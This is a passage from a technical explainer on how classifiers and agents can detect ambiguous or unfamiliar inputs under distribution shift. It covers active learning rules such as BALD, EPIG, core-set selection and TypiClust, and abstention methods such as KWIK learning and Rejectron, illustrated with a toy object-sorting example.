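The credit-scoring framework has a similar weakness. It tests whether a changed mix of borrowers, and then covariate shift, can explain a model's decline. It attributes any remaining decline to the model itself and interprets it as concept drift, so a decline caused by a missing feature would also be counted as concept drift.

Cai and colleagues also used their method to explain why a popular remedy, the *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN), did not improve deployment accuracy on satellite images. A DANN learns features that predict the training labels but make training and deployment inputs hard to tell apart. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the loss attributed to changed inputs but increased the loss attributed to changed labels.

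For example, on the belt, shape predicts every training label and the mix of shapes is the same in both places, while colour reveals which objects came from the new supplier. DANN's training objective therefore favours keeping shape and discarding colour. The resulting sorter would detect nothing unusual in the new deliveries and would put every red egg in the wrong bin.

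## Choosing which inputs to have labelled

An engineer who suspects that a classifier has learned the wrong rule can ask the trainer to label some new inputs, but the trainer only has time for a few. In *active learning*, a program chooses which inputs to ask about. The program usually has a *pool* of unlabelled inputs and a limit on how many labels it can request. It uses an *acquisition rule* to pick an input or a small batch, a person labels what it picked, and the engineer retrains the model. This cycle repeats until the program reaches its limit.

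Dasgupta (2009), in *The Two Faces of Active Learning*, describes two ways to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing inputs well. One is to shrink the set of hypotheses quickly by requesting labels for inputs on which they disagree. The other is to exploit the structure of the inputs. If the pool falls into five tight clusters, each with a single label, five answers might be enough to label everything. The first approach relies on hypothesis disagreement and the second on density and distance, so they can select entirely different inputs for the same number of labels.

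Suppose the sorter, trained on its original 1,000 objects, now has a pool of 1,000 unlabelled ones. The pool contains 940 ordinary objects (470 red cubes and 470 blue eggs), 50 red cubes measuring 20 cm and 10 red eggs of ordinary size. The trainer will label five. Five random picks would include a red egg about 5% of the time and an oversized cube about 23% of the time. A 95% chance of including a red egg would take about 260 random picks.

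### Asking where the models are uncertain

*Uncertainty sampling* chooses inputs using a single model's label probabilities. *Least confidence* picks the input whose top label has the lowest probability, *margin sampling* picks the one with the smallest gap between the top two labels, and *entropy sampling* picks the one with the highest entropy. All three pick the same input when there are two labels, but they can differ when there are three. Given one input at 50%, 50% and 0% and another at 40%, 30% and 30%, margin sampling picks the first, while least confidence and entropy sampling pick the second.

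None of these selection methods distinguishes an unsettled labelling rule from a random label. If a few grey spheres get into the pool, entropy sampling selects one first, because the five models' averaged prediction has slightly higher entropy for a sphere than for a red egg (0.693 nats against 0.674). It then selects another sphere, because the trainer labels spheres by coin toss and labelling one doesn't make the next more predictable. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes this failure and proposes *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, or BALD. BALD selects the input with the highest mutual information, which is the egg rather than a sphere.

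Houlsby and colleagues rearranged the calculation of that score into the difference of entropies given earlier, which needs only the current posterior. Computing the score directly would require updating the posterior for every possible answer to every possible question, or 2,000 updates for 1,000 objects and two labels.

*Query by committee* is an older method that trains several models and picks the input on which they disagree most. If the models have equal weight and disagreement is measured by average divergence, the method ranks inputs in the same order as BALD.

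If the committee includes both the colour rule and the shape rule, it first selects a red egg for labelling. The label eliminates one rule, which leaves no disagreement about the rest of the pool. The committee never selects the oversized cubes, because both rules classify them as rubes. But if every model has learned colour, the selection depends on whatever small differences remain among the models, and the committee may never select a red egg.

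So the way the engineer obtained the committee matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues tested their DivDis method, which trains its heads to differ, on data where a misleading feature predicted every training label. With four labels from deployment, DivDis did better than two methods of fine-tuning an ordinary network did with 128.

Retraining after every label is slow, so engineers often take the five highest-scoring inputs at once. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that this amounts to adding up the individual scores. On the sorter's pool, this method selects five red eggs with a combined score of 3.09 nats. The committee's total uncertainty about the rule is only 0.673 nats, and labelling one egg would have been almost as informative as labelling all five.

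### How many labels disagreement can save

Dasgupta illustrates the first approach with a cut-off. Suppose the sorter has to learn where the trainer divides small objects from large ones, and 1,000 unlabelled objects are arranged in order of size. If the sorter always asks about the middle object of those still in doubt, each answer rules out about half of the remaining cut-offs, so 10 questions are enough to label all 1,000 objects and 20 are enough for a million.

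Even an undemanding rule can save this much. CAL, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, takes objects as they arrive and asks about any object on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. Its efficiency depends on the *disagreement coefficient* $\theta$. Take all the hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a share $r$ of inputs, and find the share of inputs on which any of them disagree. The coefficient is the largest value of that second share divided by $r$, and for cut-offs it is 2. If some hypothesis makes no errors, CAL needs roughly

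$$\theta\,d\,\log(1/\epsilon)$$

labels to reach an error rate of $\epsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the hypotheses are. Random labelling needs about $d/\epsilon$.

Neural networks don't fit this theory well. They are so flexible that a method like CAL ends up asking for the label of every input, as Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*. The saving also shrinks when even the best hypothesis makes errors. If its error rate is $\nu$, some problems require about $d\nu^2/\epsilon^2$ labels however well the learner chooses, compared with $d\nu/\epsilon^2$ for random labelling. With $\nu$ at 10%, the learner needs at least about a tenth as many labels as random labelling would.

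A learner that keeps only its best hypothesis can settle on a worse rule than random labelling would find, even with unlimited labels. In Dasgupta's example, four groups of points along a line hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the inputs. The first group is negative, the second is positive, the third changes from negative to positive halfway along, and the fourth is positive. The first few random labels probably come from the two large groups, and the learner puts its cut-off in the third group. It then requests labels only for points near that cut-off and ends up with a 5% error rate.

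A cut-off before the second group would be wrong only 2.5% of the time. The learner never requests labels for that group because it is already confident that those points are negative. Yudkowsky's learner, which requests labels for inputs of middling brightness, has the same problem. A learner that kept every plausible cut-off would request labels for the second group, because those cut-offs would still disagree about it.

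Choosing which inputs to label sometimes helps only once the error rate is already low. Dasgupta simulated a problem with ten features, in which the best linear rule was wrong 5% of the time. After 50 labels, the active learner reached an error rate that took random labelling about 500 labels. But the active learner had no advantage until the error rate had fallen to about 8%, and it used an error bound that nobody could calculate in practice.

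### Covering the pool

The simplest rule that uses the structure of the inputs is *density weighting*, which multiplies each input's uncertainty by its density. It keeps the learner from using labels on outliers, but it can also keep it from asking about a red egg. If density is how often each pairing of colour and shape occurs in the pool, it is 52% for red cubes and 1% for red eggs. With entropy as the uncertainty, an ordinary red cube scores $0.056\times0.52$, or 0.029, and a red egg scores $0.674\times0.01$, or 0.007, so the learner asks about the cube. With mutual information, the egg still scores higher because the cube scores zero, but the cube would overtake it if its mutual information were just 0.012 nats.

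*Clustering* rules use groups of inputs to choose which ones to have labelled. One that Dasgupta describes arranges the pool in a tree of clusters and requests labels for random members of a cluster. If the labels are mixed, it splits the cluster. At the end, every input gets the majority label of its cluster. In a test on 10,000 handwritten digits, the tree contained a division into 50 clusters whose majority labels would have been wrong for only 12% of the digits.

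On the sorter's pool, this method would probably miss the red eggs. If the tree first divides objects by colour, the ten eggs are in a cluster of 530 red objects. A few members picked at random would likely all be rubes, so the cluster would look pure and the method would not split it.

*Core-set selection* spreads the labels as widely as possible. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose up to $b$ new inputs $\mathbf{s}^1$ to add to the labelled set $\mathbf{s}^0$ by solving

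$$\min_{\mathbf{s}^1:\,|\mathbf{s}^1|\le b}\;\max_i\;\min_{j\in\mathbf{s}^0\cup\mathbf{s}^1}\Delta(x_i,x_j),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between two inputs. The inner minimum is the distance from an input to its nearest labelled neighbour, and the maximum is the worst such distance in the pool, called the *covering radius*. In practice, they approximate the solution by repeatedly picking the input farthest from any labelled one.

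"Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks: A Core-Set Approach" proves an upper bound on a model's average loss over the whole pool. The bound assumes that the model fits its labelled examples perfectly and that neither its loss nor the label probabilities change abruptly with distance. It is the sum of a term that grows with the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any input in the pool to its nearest labelled example, and a term that shrinks as the pool grows. A new label improves this guarantee only if it reduces the radius.

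For the sorter, the largest training object measures about 13 cm, so the 20 cm cubes are about 7 cm from any labelled object, and one of them gets the first label. That label covers the other 49. Whether a red egg comes next depends on the features. If size is the only feature, a red egg is very close to many labelled objects. If the engineer also codes colour and shape as numbers, with red 5 units from blue and cubes 5 units from eggs, a red egg is about 5 units from the nearest labelled object and gets the second label. With a spacing of only 0.1, the eggs would be about as far from labelled objects as ordinary objects of slightly unusual size are, and the five labels might run out before an egg got one.

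The covering rule can find the red egg without any rival hypotheses, but it can't detect disagreement that doesn't show up in the distances between inputs. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, studied numerical predictions with several likely values. For example, one model might predict that an object weighs either 900 or 1,100 grams, while another predicts a bell curve around 1,000 grams with the same variance. In three sets of tests, core-set selection was competitive only when the inputs already encoded the different outcomes. Their method, which estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, matched or beat every alternative they tried.

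### When labels are few

The sorter began with 1,000 labels, but many projects begin with almost none. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that the two situations call for opposite strategies. They define an input's typicality as the inverse of its average distance to its $K$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{typicality}(x)=\left(\frac1K\sum_{x_i\in K\text{-NN}(x)}\lVert x-x_i\rVert\right)^{-1}$$

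TypiClust learns features from the unlabelled images, clusters them, and selects for labelling the most typical image in each of the largest clusters that have no label yet. Its measure of typicality is close to the inverse of the nearest-neighbour novelty score. Using ten labels chosen this way, plus the unlabelled images, a network reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. With so few labels, the usual uncertainty rules, BALD and core-set selection did no better than random selection.

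A simple model shows why. Suppose 80% of inputs belong to an easy region, where the error rate after $m$ labels is $e^{-m}$, and 20% belong to a hard region, where it takes ten times as many labels to reach the same error rate. At first, labels reduce the overall error at a rate of 0.8 per label in the easy region and 0.02 in the hard one. If the learner has been choosing inputs at random, extra labels reduce the error faster in the easy region until it has about five labels in total, and faster in the hard region after that.

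Another possible explanation is that networks trained on few labels estimate their uncertainty badly. To test this, Hacohen and colleagues trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its uncertainty to choose which images to label for a new network. The results were even worse than with the usual uncertainty rules, so poor estimates can't be the whole explanation.

TypiClust loses its advantage as labels accumulate, at a point that varies between tasks. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes a way to test whether a project has passed that point. The engineer removes a few labelled examples that a typicality-based strategy would have picked, retrains, and records the accuracy. The engineer then puts them back and does the same with examples that a high-budget strategy would have picked, and with random ones. The removal that lowers accuracy the most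 indicates which kind of example matters most at that stage.

Typical examples don't resolve concept ambiguity, even though they work in other cases. After one typical red cube and one typical blue egg, a learner that adopts the colour rule or the shape rule already agrees with the trainer on at least 99% of the pool. A mistake about red eggs would barely affect average accuracy, and more typical examples would never correct it.

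### Outliers that attract every rule

Uncertainty rules can also fail when labels are plentiful. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active-learning methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than choosing inputs at random, and sometimes did worse.

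The explanation was that about 25–30% of the examples in the pool were ones the models couldn't learn even with labels, such as questions that required reading a sign or knowing what a symbol meant. Models stayed uncertain about these examples, so uncertainty rules kept choosing them. BALD chose them because the predictions varied, and core-set selection chose them because they looked different from the labelled examples. Random choice picked them only in proportion to their share of the pool.

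When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly unlearnable examples, active learning needed a half to a third as many labels as random choice. They identified the unlearnable examples by training on the entire labelled pool, which an engineer with a limited budget can't do. Which examples are unlearnable also depends on the model. A model that can read text would presumably benefit from some of the same questions.

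BALD scores an input by how much information its label is expected to give about which hypothesis is right, assuming that one of them is. If none of them can express the correct answer, the model learns very little from the label.

### Asking about the predictions that matter

BALD has another weakness even when the hypotheses include the right one. It values all information about the hypotheses equally, whether or not it affects any input that the system will meet. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, which measures how much the label $y$ of a candidate $x$ would reveal about the label $y_*$ of an input $x_*$ drawn from a target distribution $p_*$:

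$$\text{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*\sim p_*}\big[I(y;y_*\mid x,x_*)\big]$$

Suppose the pool also contains a 60 cm purple cylinder. Two of the three colour models and one of the two shape models give a 99% probability that it is a rube, and the other two models give a 99% probability that it is a blegg. BALD gives it 0.618 nats, the same score as the red egg. But its label would provide only 0.013 nats of information about the label of a red egg, because the disagreement over the cylinder is barely related to the division between colour models and shape models. The label of one red egg would provide 0.577 nats about the label of another. If the target distribution contains 1% red eggs and no more cylinders, EPIG is therefore about 45 times as high for the egg as for the cylinder.

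If $p_*$ is the distribution of objects on the original belt, though, the egg's EPIG is zero, because that belt never carries red eggs. An engineer therefore has to draw the target inputs from deployment, but they don't need labels.

Bickford Smith and colleagues simulated a pool of 100,000 points with a budget of 50 labels. BALD favoured points at the extremes and did much worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. BALD also got worse as the pool grew, even though the distribution stayed the same, because larger pools contain more extreme points. Another test was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s when the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest in this test, and EPIG did almost as well when it drew its target inputs from the pool.

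For classification, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because it compares every candidate with many target inputs. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG also doesn't measure how much a label would reveal about the model's settings. For example, a poor choice of the length $\ell$ in a Gaussian process could make the predictions at 20 cm misleading, and therefore the EPIG scores too.

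*When, Where, How* (2026) adapts the idea to pretrained models for tabular data, which learn from labelled examples supplied with the question, without retraining. The method adds a candidate input to those examples, trying each possible label in turn, and measures how much the prediction for a target input changes. An engineer could compute the same quantity for a language model with labelled examples in its prompt.

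This score needs only one model, but it can be too low if that model is overconfident. If the model is 99% sure that a red egg is a rube, the score can't exceed 0.056 nats, the entropy of that prediction, even if the label "blegg" would change everything the model predicts about red eggs.

### What pretrained models ask about

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether active learning can resolve concept ambiguity. They used least confidence with a single pretrained network and compared it with random choice:

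| Task | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with misleading backgrounds | 11 points | 5 times |
| Animals in photographs from new camera traps | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| People in photographs, with misleading trees and buildings | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times |

On Waterbirds, the networks disproportionately selected pictures of birds on the wrong background for labelling, and accuracy on those pictures rose by about 25 points. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from active learning or got worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes features such as bird type and background easy to separate. A network that uses both features would presumably be uncertain about a waterbird on land, where they conflict, so even a single network could find such pictures. Likewise,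 a sorter that weighed colour and shape equally would choose a red egg to be labelled first.

Pretraining helped in other work too. *Plex* (2022) found that with pretrained image models, margin sampling needed roughly 20–30% fewer labels than random choice. However, *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) used a pretrained network to choose the images and then trained a different network on them from scratch. Using the pretrained network this way didn't help core-set selection, and it made a method based on predicted loss worse for most label budgets. An engineer should therefore be careful about choosing inputs with one model and training another on them.

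These experiments used models several years old, so the exact savings may not apply to current ones. The only language task in the table, the Amazon reviews, also had the smallest gain.

### Combining uncertainty and diversity

Hybrid rules try to choose inputs that are both uncertain and different from each other. BADGE, the method from Ash and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. For each unlabelled input, take the network's predicted label as if it were correct.
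2. Compute how training on that label would change the weights of the last layer. The result is a vector, which is longer when the network is less certain.
3. Pick a batch at random, one input at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest vector already in the batch.
4. Have the batch labelled, retrain the network and repeat.

With two labels and a top probability of $p$, the vector's length is $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$ times the length of the input's feature vector. Suppose the sorter's network gives a top probability of 50% for a red egg and 99% for an ordinary cube, and their feature vectors are equally long. The egg's vector is then 50 times as long as the cube's, so the egg is very likely to enter the batch. Once it does, the other nine eggs are unlikely to be selected because their vectors are almost the same, so BADGE avoids the five-egg batch. But if the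 network is 99% sure about the egg because it has learned only colour, the egg's vector is as short as the cube's.

Ash and colleagues ran 231 experiments with different networks, datasets and batch sizes, and BADGE generally matched or beat the best alternative. Choosing diverse inputs often worked better early in training and choosing uncertain ones later, which fits the findings of Hacohen and colleagues. However, BADGE started with 100 random labels in these experiments. In the TypiClust experiments, it did no better than random choice when there were only a handful of labels.

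### Picking a rule

If someone can name the rival hypotheses, disagreement between them is the most efficient guide to which inputs to label. The engineer can add the colour and shape rules to the committee by hand, request a label for one red egg, and check whether the remaining hypotheses still disagree before requesting another. If the pool contains no red eggs, the engineer can make one by painting an egg.

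A covering rule is better when the rival hypotheses are unknown and the features are few and well chosen. On the sorter's pool, it finds both kinds of unusual object with two labels. But with 20 yes-or-no features, almost every object could be a new combination, and five labels would cover hardly any of the combinations. The engineer then needs some measure of disagreement to decide which combinations to have labelled, and EPIG can restrict the choice to those that affect predictions on inputs in deployment. For a project with almost no labels, typical examples are the best start.

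Whichever rule the engineer uses, they should also have some random inputs labelled, because the inputs chosen by the rule can't be used directly to estimate the error rate. Suppose the trainer means shape but the sorter has learned colour. If the engineer has five red eggs labelled, the sorter will be wrong about all five, although it is wrong about only 1% of the pool.

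## Deciding how to act on each score

New labels will improve the next version of the sorter, but the current version still has to do something with every object that arrives. It can choose a bin, ask the trainer, or put the object aside for a person to deal with later. The best choice depends on both scores. In this table, novelty is again judged by size:

| Novelty | Disagreement | Example | What to do | Why |
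|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 10 cm red cube | Proceed | Training included many objects like it |
| High | Low | 20 cm red cube | Check the representation and look for more hypotheses before relying on the prediction | The rules agree, but nobody has tested them at this size |
| Low | High | 10 cm red egg | Ask a question that separates the rules, or take an action that all of them accept | One answer could settle the label, and more objects from the old belt could not |
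| High | High | 20 cm red egg | Stop or use a fallback, then ask | Both the rule and its reach are in doubt |

The engineer checks the 20 cm red cube and can switch off the size alarm if size can't affect the label. If a plausible rule does depend on size, perhaps because large objects don't fit in the rube bin, the engineer can add it to the ensemble. The hypotheses then disagree about the cube, so there is a specific question to ask the trainer.

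The 20 cm red egg is a poor object to ask the trainer about, because an answer of "blegg" could be due to its shape or its size. Asking about a small red egg and a large red cube tests shape and size separately, and the large egg can stay in a holding bin until the trainer has answered.

Sometimes no action satisfies every rule. If a sorter has only two bins, putting a red egg in either one breaks the colour rule or the shape rule, so the engineer has to provide a third option. In CoinRun, however, a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, an agent can satisfy both "reach the coin" and "go right" by collecting the coin on its way to the right-hand end.

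### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose an object in the wrong bin costs €10 and a question takes €1 of the trainer's time. If the sorter's best guess has a probability $p$ of being wrong, guessing costs $10p$ euros on average. Asking is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{\text{cost of asking}+\text{cost of delay}}{\text{cost of an error}},$$

which is 10% if the belt keeps moving while the trainer answers. The five models give an ordinary red cube a 1% chance of going in the wrong bin, so guessing costs 10 cents and the sorter should proceed. For the red egg, the chance is 40.2% and guessing costs €4.02, so it should ask. If the belt has to stop, at a cost of €4, the threshold rises to 50%. The sorter would then never ask, because its best guess between two labels is wrong at most half the time. A holding bin avoids most of that delay.

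This calculation counts only the present egg. An answer also lowers the chance of an error on each later red egg from 40.2% to about 2%, which saves €3.82 per egg. Even a €50 question pays for itself if at least 13 more red eggs will arrive. Asking about a grey sphere brings no such saving, because each grey sphere's label is a coin toss.

The formula is less useful for the 20 cm red cube. The models still give a 1% chance of error, but they haven't been tested at that size, so the engineer has to estimate the chance. At 5%, guessing costs 50 cents on average and the sorter should proceed. If a large object in the wrong bin could break a €1,000 machine, guessing costs €50 on average and the threshold falls to 0.1%, a risk too low to establish from agreement among untested models.

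The threshold also assumes that the models' probabilities are calibrated. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, reports tests of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. Models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, but the probability of their chosen answer still helped to predict whether it was right. An engineer can therefore rank inputs by these probabilities and use labelled examples to find where the error rate crosses the threshold.

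If nobody can quantify how bad an error is, the engineer can set a maximum error rate for accepted inputs and then accept as many as that limit allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this approach. But the average error rate can stay low even when errors are frequent on a rare kind of input. If 1% of objects are red eggs, a sorter that guesses on every object has an error rate of about 1.4%, so a 2% limit would let it guess on every red egg.

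### Saying "I don't know"

Some theorists don't use error probabilities. They assume that one hypothesis in a known set is exactly right, and have the learner abstain wherever the hypotheses that still fit the data disagree.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that may say "I don't know" but must otherwise be accurate, with high probability. Inputs can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, and the learner sees the correct label only after it abstains. With a finite set $H$ of hypotheses and noise-free labels, it works like this:

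1. Discard every hypothesis that conflicts with a label seen so far.
2. If the remaining hypotheses agree about the new input, give their answer.
3. If they disagree, say "I don't know", and use the label to discard at least one more.

The learner therefore abstains at most $|H|-1$ times. For the sorter's four rules (colour, shape, "both" and "either"), the limit is three, but two questions are enough, one about a red egg and one about a blue cube.

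A simpler learner in the same paper relies on novelty. It stores every label and abstains on any input it hasn't seen. This works whatever the correct rule is, but the learner may abstain far more often. In one example, one regular at a bar starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so a learner that tracks hypotheses abstains at most 379 times before it can always predict whether there will be a fight. A learner that only stores labels might abstain once for each of the 1,048,576 possible groups of customers.

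Tracking hypotheses can also require many abstentions. Suppose an object is a rube only if it has every feature in some set, and the learner doesn't know which of $n$ features are in that set. A learner that may guess makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. With 40 features, the first makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may have to abstain roughly a million times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners that may make a few mistakes to abstain less. Noise also adds abstentions. The method of Li, Littman and Walsh abstains 185 times to estimate the share of rubes among grey spheres to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

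If the trainer actually sorts by metal, all four of the sorter's rules are wrong. The limit on abstentions still holds, but the answers may be wrong. When its rules agree, the learner gets no label to correct it.

### Predicting only where every hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, apply the same rule to a learner that trains once, on $m$ random examples. If the correct hypothesis is in the set, this learner never makes an error, wherever its inputs come from. No other strategy that guarantees no errors can answer more inputs, because when two surviving hypotheses disagree on an input, either could be correct.

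The price is the share of inputs it leaves unanswered. For a finite set $F$ of hypotheses about a set $X$ of possible inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the training distribution that it answers is at least

$$1-\frac1m\Big((\ln 2)\min\{|F|,|X|\}+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

With four rules, four kinds of object and 1,000 examples, that is 99.4% at 95% confidence. This figure applies only to the original belt. When a quarter of the new supplier's objects are red eggs, the sorter abstains on a quarter of that supplier's objects.

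With infinitely many hypotheses, the learner may have to abstain on every input. In an example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, all the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true boundary is a straight line between them. Between any two training points, the arc bulges past the segment that joins them, so some line that fits the training labels cuts off a new point there. The lines that fit therefore disagree on every new input, however many examples the learner has. If the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians, though, a learner with straight-line boundaries is guaranteed to answer some share of them. To decide when to abstain, the learner can simply add the new input to the training set with each label in turn, and abstain if a straight boundary can fit both versions.

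Abstaining can still help when no hypothesis is perfect. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) show that a learner can match the best hypothesis in the set, including its errors, while rejecting a smaller share of inputs as training data grow. The exact method generally takes too much computation, so they approximate it.

### Arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues get a guarantee for many infinite sets of rules by tolerating a few errors and examining the unlabelled test inputs first. Their algorithm, Rejectron, finds a rival that matches its classifier on the training inputs but not on the test inputs, rejects every input on which the two differ, and repeats this until no rival differs on more than a small share of the remaining test inputs. With $n$ training examples, $n$ test inputs and rules of VC dimension $d$, define

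$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron accepts but mislabels at most $2\epsilon^*$ of the test distribution and rejects at most $\epsilon^*$ of the training distribution. This guarantee holds for any test inputs, provided the correct rule is in the hypothesis class and stays the same between training and testing.

For the sorter's four rules, $d=2$. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the guarantee is that errors occur on at most 79% of test objects, which is too weak to be useful. With a million examples, the guarantee is errors on at most 3.1% of test objects and rejections of at most 1.5% of objects on the original belt.

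No method can guarantee few rejections on the test inputs, because all of them might be unfamiliar. The rejection rate on test inputs can exceed the rate on the training distribution by at most the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. For the new supplier, this distance is 25%, which is enough to reject every red egg, and Rejectron would do so even for a colour sorter that labels them all correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where training data underrepresent some people, as with face images, because it would reject some groups more often than others. They prefer collecting more diverse data.

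Rejectron also must find the rule with the fewest errors on a labelled dataset, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. Researchers therefore proposed *testable learning with distribution shift*, in which the learner accepts or rejects a whole test set. It must accept when the test and training distributions are the same, and its error must be low whenever it accepts.

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole sets yields one for judging each input, and vice versa. When a learner rejects a whole set, it has found some difference between the test and training inputs. Their algorithm uses many such differences to divide the inputs into regions, then rejects regions made up almost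 entirely of test inputs. The equivalence means that both tasks are probably intractable even for straight-line rules. Assumptions about the training distribution can help, and *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) uses them to get efficient algorithms for some small networks. It also helps to let the learner request labels, and Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for straight-line rules that, before seeing the test set, requests labels for inputs it chooses.

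Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, consider a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary inserts others. The learner is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only on ordinary inputs. For a million inputs and $d=2$, a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs makes at most 96 mistakes and, on average, at most two unnecessary abstentions. Without that knowledge, the best balanced guarantee is on the order of 1,400 of each, even against an adversary who fixes every insertion in advance. Knowing the input density therefore helps even a learner that abstains because of disagreement.

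### Becoming more cautious as a reward splinters

Armstrong applies a similar idea to agents that pursue a reward. Some designs limit how hard an agent optimises, for instance by making it pick at random from its best 10% of actions. Armstrong objects that settings like this 10% don't show when the agent should be more careful. Armstrong proposes that an agent become conservative when its reward splinters into several natural interpretations, and very conservative when it splinters a lot.

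An agent can be conservative by choosing the action with the best worst-case score across interpretations. Armstrong also suggests adding the logarithms of the rewards. Suppose an agent trained on videos of happy people can't tell whether the intended reward is $R_1$ (happy people) or $R_2$ (videos of happy people). If each reward is proportional to the money spent on it and videos are cheaper, maximising $R_1+R_2$ would put the whole budget into videos. Maximising $\log R_1+\log R_2$ would split the budget evenly whatever the prices, so the agent would still make a lot of people happy, though it would also make a lot of pointless videos.

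### When nobody has the answer

Asking works only if the person has an answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are not yet defined. More feedback is enough for the first kind, but the agent needs some other way to resolve ambiguity in the second. Armstrong's example is honour, which has meant reputation, chastity, personal integrity and much else. Somebody who had always seen these together might have had no view about which one mattered when only some of them were present.

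The trainer may likewise never have thought about red eggs. If their answer changes with the wording of the question, the sorter has probably reached a case their rule doesn't cover. Any answer is then a new decision, and the engineer should record it as one rather than treat it as evidence about the old rule.

It can also be hard to work out how to ask the question. One reader of Armstrong's work was optimistic about detecting conflicts between hypotheses, but much less sure what a future general AI should do next. An image classifier can show someone a disputed picture, but if two complicated abstract concepts inside an AI diverge, there may be nothing comparable to show. The reader didn't know how to write code that would ask about them. The AI could use its own intelligence to work out how to ask, if it wanted to learn what the person meant. But asking would then depend on that motivation,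 so it could no longer serve as a safeguard for it.

This difficulty doesn't arise with the sorter because the trainer can look at a red egg. For more abstract concepts, an engineer could describe two outcomes that the rival interpretations rank differently and ask which is better. However, the description might omit what matters.

### Experiments on asking for help

Plaut argues that agents will inevitably meet situations unlike their training, and that some of these are ambiguous in ways the training data can't resolve. A coffee-making robot trained on clear worktops can't know whether breaking a vase is bad. Constant supervision doesn't scale, so Plaut wants agents to recognise such situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives.

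Plaut and colleagues tested this in CoinRun with the coin moved to random places. At each step, the agent could continue or hand over to an expert for the rest of the level. They compared several rules for when to hand over, each at different handover rates. An ensemble and a standard novelty detector did no better than handing over whole levels at random. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent handed over when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, and under the other, it handed over with a fixed probability at every step.

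The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has missed the coin spends longer in the level, so it has more chances to ask. Plaut points out that this helps only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. The rule would be dangerous if pursuing the wrong goal caused immediate damage. Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually test.

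The researchers tested quitting, rather than asking, in 12 language models that use tools. They gave the models 144 simulated tasks, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Telling the models that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment had no comparison prompt that only stressed safety, so it doesn't show whether the option to quit mattered. The longer prompt also covers both unclear instructions and unfamiliar situations, so the scores don't show which of the two the models responded to.

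Plaut also describes two theoretical results for agents whose mistakes can be permanent. An agent that can ask a mentor for help can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. It asks when a situation is too far from its experience, so it must measure similarity perfectly, and what it learns in one situation must carry over to similar ones. A size-only representation would break the second condition because it treats a red egg as identical to a red cube. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) instead extends Goldwasser and colleagues' Rejectron to agents that hand over to an expert partway through a task.

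Without a mentor, the agent needs a safe fallback that earns nothing, and a guarantee that rewards don't change abruptly as situations become less familiar. Suppose the sorter earns €5 for a 10 cm object, and the reward can fall by at most €1 for each extra centimetre. It can handle objects up to 15 cm without risking a loss, but a 20 cm object might cost it €5. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm takes small risks of this kind to find out where the sorter still works, and uses the fallback for anything too unfamiliar, even objects it would have sorted correctly.

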